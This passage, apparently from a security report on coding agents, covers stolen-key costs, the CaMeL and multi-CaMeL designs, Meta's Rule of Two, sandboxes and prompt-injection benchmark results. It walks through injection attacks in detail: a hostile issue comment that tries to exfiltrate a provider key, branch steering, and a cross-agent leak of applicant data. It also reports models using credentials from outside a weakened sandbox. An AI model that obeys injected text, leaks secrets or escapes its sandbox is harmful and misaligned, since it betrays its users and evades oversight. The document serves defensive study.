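or $3,840 an hour. If r is the cost per minute, t the number of minutes until someone disables the key, and L the amount left under the spending cap, the loss is the smaller of r × t and L.

The table compares a theft that the team stops after one hour with one that runs for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. Anthropic caps the Scale tier at $200,000 a month. The first column is for customers with individual contracts, who have no monthly cap and are assumed to have the same rate limits as the Scale tier. The last column is for a team that has set its own cap and has $2,000 left under it.

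| Time until the key stops working | No cap | Anthropic's cap of $200,000 | $2,000 left under the team's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,840 | $3,840 | $2,000 |
| 60 hours | $230,400 | $200,000 | $2,000 |

With $2,000 left, the thief would reach the team's cap after about 31 minutes. Few teams would notice a theft that quickly, so the cap limits the loss more than faster detection could. The Scale tier's cap would take 52 hours to reach, so it does little to protect a small team. Smaller customers on the Start tier are already better protected, because the same model can cost at most $8 a minute there by this calculation, and Anthropic stops all use at $500 a month.

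The real loss would be smaller. Anthropic limits how quickly an organisation's usage can rise, so a thief couldn't start at full speed, and the team's own work would use part of the allowance. When Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, strangers used 100 million tokens, which would cost between $800 and $4,000 at Fable 5.2's prices.

The loss could also be larger because Anthropic sets separate rate limits for several models, and a thief could use more than one at once. Cached text costs less but doesn't count towards the usual input limit. A spending cap covers all of this use, which is another reason not to rely on rate limits alone.

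A low rate limit still slows spending, which gives the team more time to respond. If the team restricts the project's workspace to 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens a minute, the cost at full speed falls to $1.60 a minute, or $5,760 over the 60 hours. This limit suits a review agent, which seldom needs to handle many large pull requests at once.

If a thief uses a stolen key to reach the spending cap, the team's agents stop too, until the next month or until an administrator raises the cap. The administrator should delete the stolen key first. If the cap applies to only one workspace, projects in other workspaces can keep running.

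An identity token would instead limit the loss by expiring. A thief who copied one with ten minutes left could spend at most $640 by the same calculation. But an attacker who controls a running job could keep requesting new tokens, so the job needs a time limit.

Replacing keys on a schedule does little against a fast theft. If a team replaces its keys every 90 days and a theft happens at a random time, the stolen key works for another 45 days on average unless someone notices. Scheduled replacement is more useful against old copies in logs and repositories. According to daily.dev, GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets leaked in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026.

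For a routine replacement, the team can install the new key before deleting the old one, so nothing stops working. After a suspected theft, it should delete the old key first and accept the interruption. In both cases, the team should then check that the provider rejects the old key, as Cline now does with its own credentials.

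## Separating untrusted text from privileged tools

A vault protects a key, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised. Some designs therefore control the agent's actions as well as its secrets, so that hostile text can reach a model without determining what the tools do.

### How CaMeL divides the work

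Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model controls the tools and another reads the untrusted text.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two models and an interpreter. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, for example to find a date in an email, but cannot call tools. The interpreter runs the program and stores the results of tool calls in variables, whose contents the planning model never receives.

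This separation protects the choice of tool calls but not the data that goes into them. An attacker could get the quarantined model to return a false address, and the program would then send a file there. To prevent this, the interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security policies written as small Python functions.

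### One attempted key leak

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to email a project's deployment settings to the engineer named in an issue. The settings file contains the project's provider key, and an outsider has added a hostile comment to the issue.

1. The planner reads the maintainer's request. It writes a program that fetches the issue, asks the quarantined model for the engineer's address, reads the settings file and emails it to that address.
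2. The interpreter fetches the issue and labels its text as coming from a public source.
3. The quarantined model reads the comment, which tells it to collect the machine's environment variables and send them to a server. Even if the model obeys, it has no tool for this, and the program contains no such step.
4. The attacker tries again with a comment that gives the attacker's own address as the engineer's. The quarantined model returns that address, and the program is now about to send the key to the attacker.
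5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels. Only the project's maintainers may read the settings file, and the address belongs to none of them. The policy forbids sending private data to anyone who may not read it, so the interpreter refuses the call.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label when the program puts it in the "to" field, so a policy can check that field for the label.

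The last step works only if someone has written the right policy. Without it, the agent would send the key in an email that was already part of the planner's plan.

Other attacks can succeed using only permitted calls. If the plan approves a pull request when the quarantined model finds no flaw, hostile text can cause that model to report none. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the text selects among steps already in the plan but can't add new ones. CaMeL would therefore not reliably prevent the manipulated reviews in GitInject.

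The harness must also correctly separate trusted text from untrusted text. If it gave the planner a CLAUDE.md file from an unmerged pull request, the outsider who wrote the file could influence the plan. Tool descriptions from a hostile MCP server would create the same problem.

### What CaMeL costs and what later work changed

Maloyan and Namiot (2026) report in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee in force. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

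CaMeL reduced task completion more in newer tests. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it with five models on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent hands parts of a professional task to four specialist agents. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

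The loss occurs partly because the planner has to write its program before anyone has seen the data. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner couldn't look at a result and adapt. This restriction may reduce a coding agent's performance more, since an agent fixing a failing test usually reads the error message before it decides which file to open. Neither AgentDojo nor AssetOpsBench consists of coding tasks, so the size of the loss for coding agents is unknown.

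CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add instructions to the prompt.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security gap between agents. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent kept the instruction from its own planner but included a summary of the data in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

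The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attempts for each model and design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
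| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. All these tests ran without data policies, so they show how well the designs protect the plan but don't test the check that stopped the key leak in the example above.

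Other work changes the interpreter. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches a tool call, and *CaMeLoT* adds verification before the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes replacing Python with a language designed for security, whose type system would include the labels.

### The Rule of Two and the review agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a simpler limit that works with existing harnesses. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

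- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run unless a person or another reliable check approves its actions. The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the rule's third property also includes changing state, so it covers a hijacked agent that merges bad code without stealing anything.

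The review agent from the first section has all three properties. The table shows what happens when a project removes each one.

| Property removed | How the agent works | What the project loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and sensitive systems | It reads strangers' pull requests and posts comments, on a machine with no secrets or private code | Tests that need credentials; comparison with private code or unpublished security reports; automatic fixes and merges |
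| Outside communication and changes | It reads strangers' pull requests beside private code and writes a draft, which a maintainer checks and posts | Immediate comments, labels and approvals; looking things up on the web |
| Untrustworthy input | It reviews only trusted authors' changes, with full access | Automatic review of strangers' pull requests; reading public issues and web pages |

For a public project, the first option is probably best, because a useful review needs little more than the public code. The review still requires a provider key and a token for posting comments, so a proxy should hold the key and a separate job should post the comment. A stranger could still manipulate the review, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover such lower-consequence results of prompt injection.

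The second option suits a company whose agent has to read private code. It depends on the maintainer actually reading the draft. Meta notes that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could read web pages, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens private code. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

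Two sessions that each follow the rule can break it together if they share files, as Elad Meged showed with the shared folder in OpenAI's workflow. A project that splits its review agent into two jobs therefore has to treat everything the first job produces as untrusted.

### What sandboxes and egress allowlists add

CaMeL's interpreter can prevent a contributor's tests from running, but it can't control what the test code does once it starts. An operating-system sandbox can, because it restricts a process and the programs that process starts, regardless of the model's output. It can hide files outside the project's folder and block the kind of process inspection that exposed keys in Gemini CLI and Copilot.

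An egress allowlist limits where code can send the data it is still able to read. Maloyan and Namiot recommend combining one with a separate container for each project, holding only the folders that project needs. With an allowlist, though, the agent can't install a new package or read documentation unless someone has approved the source.

Neither control checks whose data is leaving. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected agent can put a secret in a plausible message. Meged's leak through Hugging Face's download counts also used an approved site. CaMeL's labels could stop both leaks if the policies covered those calls, so sandboxes and CaMeL complement each other.

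A sandbox also shouldn't rely on the model to stay inside it. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Even with Mythos 5.2, a key left within reach would have been at risk in some scenarios.

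### The case for relying on better models

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, which raises the objection that if a model can't be fooled, such designs reduce the number of tasks it completes without improving security.

The strongest figures on resistance to prompt injection come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its public competitions that had worked well across models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. In coding scenarios, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.3%. The overall attack success rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic tested its models without its special safeguards against prompt injection.

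Those safeguards can help further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that with Anthropic's own software, no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Several recent models also resisted requests to steal credentials in the GitInject comparison and the replay of real GitHub attacks.

Better models also offer protection that separation can't, since neither a sandbox nor the Rule of Two helps a reviewer notice that a code comment is false.

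### The case for assuming that models will be fooled

Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a model's score depends on that set. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September card, it is 4.8%, but by then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The safeguards in the test had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

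Anthropic's card also includes a coding test against a stronger attacker, Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns to write better injections. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With all three models using extended thinking, it succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, 27 against Opus 5 and seven against Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 had the best score against the fixed attacks but the worst of these three against Shade. When Anthropic switched on probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions, Shade still succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 18 scenarios.

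Shade had advantages that few real attackers have. It had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, and nobody blocked it after failed attempts. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so these figures describe the previous version.

People can also find attacks that fixed tests miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do harm and usually also hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average in coding scenarios was 2.51%.

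Opus 4.5 had a low attack success rate, but attackers still succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For all models, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need defences in the system around the model. They also stress that participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so the rates are an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

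Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and later opened a bug bounty for attacks on production harnesses. The bounty should give better evidence about complete products.

Defences added to a model have done worse than their developers expected. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Adaptive attacks, which repeatedly try a text, measure how close it came to working and revise it, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

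| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | Near zero | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Nasr and colleagues show that a good score against old attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. None of the 12 defences they tested separates planning from untrusted data as CaMeL does, so their results don't show that CaMeL's checks would fail. They attacked models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages don't apply to current ones.

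The review by Maloyan and Namiot similarly concludes that most of the 18 defences it covers stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. It adds little independent evidence, because the reviewers ran no experiments and took many of their figures from Nasr and colleagues. Some of those figures don't match the original. For example, the review reports an 89% attack success rate against a filter called PIGuard, while Nasr and colleagues report 71%. The review also counts 18 defences in its abstract but 12 in its list of contributions.

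Security rules in the prompt can reduce harmful actions, but they don't replace enforcement. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distilled known attacks into instructions for coding agents. With these instructions, agents across six models carried out 43.6% of harmful requests, down from 67.4%. The researchers didn't test the instructions against attackers who adapted to them.

On this evidence, a team shouldn't rely on the model to keep a key safe. It can remove the key or stop it from being sent out, with little effect on a review agent's work. But no rule outside the model can judge the quality of the review, so a model that better resists prompt injection is worth paying for to protect that quality.

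### Low success rates over many attempts

An attacker who fails can open another issue. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The table applies it to the Shade results with Anthropic's probes switched on and compares the prediction with what happened.

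| Model, with extended thinking | Success per attempt | Predicted chance of a success in 200 attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 98% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 54% | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 16% | 5 of 40 (13%) |

The formula predicts too many broken scenarios because the attempts weren't independent. Many attempts succeeded in the easy scenarios, while all 200 failed in others. An earlier Gray Swan test shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100, compared with the 99% the formula predicts after 100.

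Even the observed attack success rates are high when something as valuable as a publishing token is at risk. Fewer than four in 1,000 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, but at least one attempt succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios. A maintainer can't easily tell in advance whether a project resembles an easy scenario or a hard one.

The lack of independence also creates a risk across projects, because many run the same model in the same harness, and an injection that works on one may work on others. In the 2025 competition, small variations on one attack template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

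To keep the chance of a theft below 1% over 200 independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be under 0.005%, or one in 20,000. A tester would need about 60,000 attempts without a single success to establish this with 95% confidence. Reducing the number of attempts is much easier, for instance by limiting how often one account can start the agent and suspending automatic runs after a probe detects an attack. However, an attacker can open new accounts, and could deliberately trigger the suspension to stop the project's reviews.
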